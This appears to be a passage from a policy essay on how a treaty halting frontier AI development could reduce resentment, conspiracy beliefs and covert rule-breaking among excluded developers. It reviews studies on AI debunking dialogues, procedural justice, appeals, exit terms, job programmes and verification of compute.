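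In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against that evidence. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. The conversations did not reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened, so similar conversations might not talk developers out of accurate complaints.

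In a 2025 experiment with 955 people, *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs Even When the AI Is Perceived as Human*, Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs about equally well whether they described the model as an AI tool or as a human expert. This suggests that the evidence matters more than who presents it. However, the participants had no particular quarrel with either, whereas a developer might refuse to listen to a chatbot made by one of the companies they suspect.

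The same technique can spread conspiracy theories. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. A version without safeguards that argued for the theory increased belief about as much as the debunking version reduced it. A later corrective conversation reversed the increase. An aggrieved group could therefore use an open-weight model to persuade people, and a regulator would be competing with it.

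These methods also depend on having good evidence to present. Someone arguing about the Kennedy assassination can draw on decades of public investigation, but a regulator that keeps its evidence classified would have little to show. The experiments measured belief rather than lawbreaking, so it is unclear whether correcting a belief would also weaken step four.

### One rule for leaders and newcomers

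A rule that stops everyone, including the leading developers, addresses step one directly, because fewer people can see rivals doing what they themselves are forbidden to do. It may also help with step three, since perceived discrimination correlates strongly with conspiracy belief.

The treaty's weak point is that the leading developers could keep selling their older models. Governments could make them withdraw these models, but hundreds of millions of people use such models. Requiring the leaders to license their older models to newcomers on fixed terms would be less disruptive. A newcomer such as Tern could then build products on a strong model without training one. This would reduce the leaders' advantage, but more companies would hold models that someone might steal.

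Exemptions cause a similar problem. It would be wasteful to block a large training run for a medical model just because it exceeds a limit meant for general-purpose AI. But under the draft, the head of the technical body decides which activities are safe enough, and the United States and China can each veto the decision. If a large company got an exemption and Tern did not, Tern's founder would suspect favouritism.

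The technical body could publish its criteria before anyone applied, then list every exemption with the reason for it. But fixed criteria are easier to exploit, since a company could describe a general-purpose model as a medical one. Inspectors would need some discretion to catch this, and the applicants they refused would again be suspicious of it.

Military and intelligence data centres are even harder to inspect. The draft would allow lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites and use more automated checks instead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this different treatment could damage the agreement if people see it as unfair. The alternative is to let foreign inspectors move freely around military data centres, which neither government is likely to accept.

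### A say and an appeal

Consultation and appeals should reduce the feeling of powerlessness at step two. They might also weaken step four, because someone who respects the process may obey a decision they dislike. *Why People Obey the Law* (Tyler, 1990) makes the classic case for this. Tyler's team interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law, and their views of legitimacy depended a good deal on how fairly they thought the police and courts had treated them.

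*Procedural Justice Perceptions, Legitimacy Beliefs, and Compliance with the Law* (Walters and Bolger, 2019) found the same general pattern across 64 studies. Most of this research is correlational, though. People may come to resent the police after breaking the law, or a general respect for authority may lead people both to obey and to judge officials kindly.

Field experiments have produced mixed results:

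- In Queensland, Mazerolle and colleagues (2013) had officers follow a respectful script at 30 randomly chosen drink-driving checkpoints and behave as usual at 30 others. Drivers who heard the script had better opinions of the police.
- MacQueen and Bradford (2015) tried a similar approach in Scotland, and drivers' trust in the police fell compared with the control group. They later attributed this partly to poor communication with the officers, who felt that their own managers had treated them unfairly.
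- Weisburd and colleagues (2022) tested intensive training in fair procedures at 120 high-crime locations in three American cities. Officers with the training made about 60 percent fewer arrests, and recorded crime was 14 percent lower than in the comparison areas. But residents did not see the police as significantly more legitimate, which is how the theory says the training should work.

In *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), Nagin and Telep concluded that researchers had not shown that fair treatment causes people to obey the law. The American trial is more encouraging, but a driver at a checkpoint has much less at stake than a founder whose company may close.

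The evidence on conspiracy belief is weaker. Van Prooijen (2018) argued in *Empowerment as a Tool to Reduce Belief in Conspiracy Theories* that giving people a sense of control and a voice in decisions should make them less suspicious. His small experiment on the Amsterdam metro fits this idea, but in Stojanov and colleagues' first study, recalling being in control made no significant difference.

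In surveys of more than 5,000 Dutch people, van Prooijen (2017) found that less educated people believed more in conspiracy theories partly because they felt more powerless. Giving people more power might therefore weaken such beliefs, but the surveys didn't test this. Letting excluded developers appeal would also give them political control, which is more closely linked to conspiracy belief than a general sense of control over one's life.

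The draft treaty offers excluded developers very little recourse. Only governments can raise a dispute, so Tern would first have to persuade its own government to complain. The accused government must then acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and respond within five days. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, much as the Fable order took effect before anyone could contest it.

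A national appeals panel could fill the gap. Its members would be people who did not make the original decision, and they would have perhaps 30 days to rule. The restriction should stay in force during the appeal, because otherwise a developer could finish a dangerous training run before losing. The developer would then bear the cost of any delay. If Tern's thirty staff cost $500,000 a month, a six-month appeal would cost it $3 million even if it won.

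Regulators could make a halt seem fairer for a while by holding hearings that can't change anything, but a founder who discovered that a hearing was a formality would have good reason to distrust the next one. Regulators may be tempted to hold such hearings anyway, because people can value having a say even when it has no influence. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) let some students comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, others only afterwards, and others not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to influence the target thought it fairer than those who had no say.

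### How the halt would end

A developer who expects a halt to last forever has less reason to wait than one who expects a decision in three years. Stating the conditions for ending the halt should therefore help with steps two and four. The evidence for this is mostly historical and weak. One example is the contrast between the 1974 pause and the rules on edited embryos.

Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting the halt, including a years-long record of solving problems in AI safety and strong controls on misuse. The treaty would have no end date. All members could attend a review conference every three years, but only the Executive Council could change the terms, and only unanimously. An American or Chinese veto could therefore keep the halt in place after it had served its purpose.

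Other treaties offer little guidance on when a halt should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly say how an individual country may leave.

Finke compares several ways to end or relax an AI agreement. A fixed term is easy to check, but companies that expected the agreement to lapse could spend the final year preparing to race. A council of experts could decide when AI had become safe enough, but governments might disagree with its view of the risks. Companies would also work hard to meet whatever test the council set, whether or not this made AI safer, and anyone who benefited from the halt could try to prolong it.

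Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming safely. Excluded developers would know when to expect those conditions, but not what they would be. The fixed period would also give lobbyists a deadline to work towards. If the organisation missed the date without a good explanation, developers who had waited patiently might feel deceived.

A country that left the treaty early would recreate the original problem, because its developers could resume work while others remained shut out. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and make the departing country give up its large chip clusters. Finke suggests four months' notice, partly because the fastest-built leading data centre took about that long to construct. A shorter notice period gives governments more freedom to respond to a rival outside the treaty, but leaves everyone else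 less time to prevent a new race.

### Paid work for people who lose theirs

Lawful, interesting work gives developers an alternative to breaking the rule. It should mainly affect step four, by making a secret project less attractive, and perhaps step two, by showing displaced researchers that someone still wants their skills.

Scher and colleagues cite a good precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, and about 20 percent said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, while Russian grants made no such difference.

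The survey is unusually relevant because its respondents were skilled professionals with knowledge that other governments wanted. But Western funders did not award grants at random, and scientists who were already friendly to the West may have been more likely to apply. Respondents also reported what they would consider doing rather than what they had done.

Paying 5,000 AI researchers $500,000 a year would cost $2.5 billion annually, which is a lot for a research programme but little compared with what companies spend on AI. The public might object to subsidising some of the best-paid people in the world. The money also may not make up for the work they lost, since a researcher who wanted to build superintelligence could find medical software dull.

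Research on AI safety would probably appeal to more of the excluded developers, but it uses many of the same skills and sometimes the same experiments as the forbidden work. Suspicion persisted under the ban on biological weapons because the ban allowed research on defences. Open publication and mixed international teams would make safety research easier to trust, although some results might be too dangerous to publish.

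### Checks that outsiders can see

Verification can weaken three steps. It shows developers that their rivals have stopped, provides evidence against rumours of secret work, and makes chips harder to hide. Without verification, a ban can fail, as the unverified ban on biological weapons did.

The draft would do this much better for governments than for developers. The technical body would give everything it learned to the United States and China. The public would see details only if the body's head decided that releasing them might reduce the risk of extinction, so Tern's founder would have to trust two governments that had just shut down the company's main business.

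The technical body could publish much more without revealing trade secrets. Regular reports could give the number of monitored chips, inspections and confirmed violations, along with approvals and refusals by company size. Independent scientists could join some inspections and publish a short statement on whether they saw everything they asked to see. Founders could then check whether the rule favoured large companies, and some might find that it did.

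Chips are easier to check than research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers could have come up with about half of the new methods in two leading models using fewer than eight H100 chips. Nobody can reliably find every cluster that small. Inspectors could therefore say with some confidence that nobody was training a very large model, but they couldn't rule out research into how to train one with less compute.

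Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If effort is proportional to the number of researchers, 50 to 500 of the original 5,000 would remain. If the guess is right, a founder who suspected that someone was still doing the research would probably be correct.

To find the rest, Scher considers measures such as interviews, rewards for whistleblowers, monitoring software on work computers and undercover operations. Some of these could create the suspicion that the other design features are meant to reduce. If officials ran undercover operations, for example, a researcher would have good reason to wonder whether a new business contact secretly worked for the government.

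Experiments offer some reassurance about monitoring. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), students played a game in which one player could force another to contribute a minimum amount. Many players contributed less when forced than when trusted. But *Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) repeated the experiment and found that the losses from this reaction were usually too small to cancel the benefits of control. The reaction could be stronger in practice, because having a foreign inspector read one's research notes is much more intrusive than being made to contribute a few tokens in a game.

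Checks on large chip clusters are the least intrusive, because inspectors can learn a lot from buildings, sales records and electricity use without questioning individuals. Closer monitoring of people makes most sense for the small number who have both the relevant skills and access to enough computing power. These people should know what inspectors may collect, how long inspectors may keep it, and whom to complain to if an inspector goes too far.
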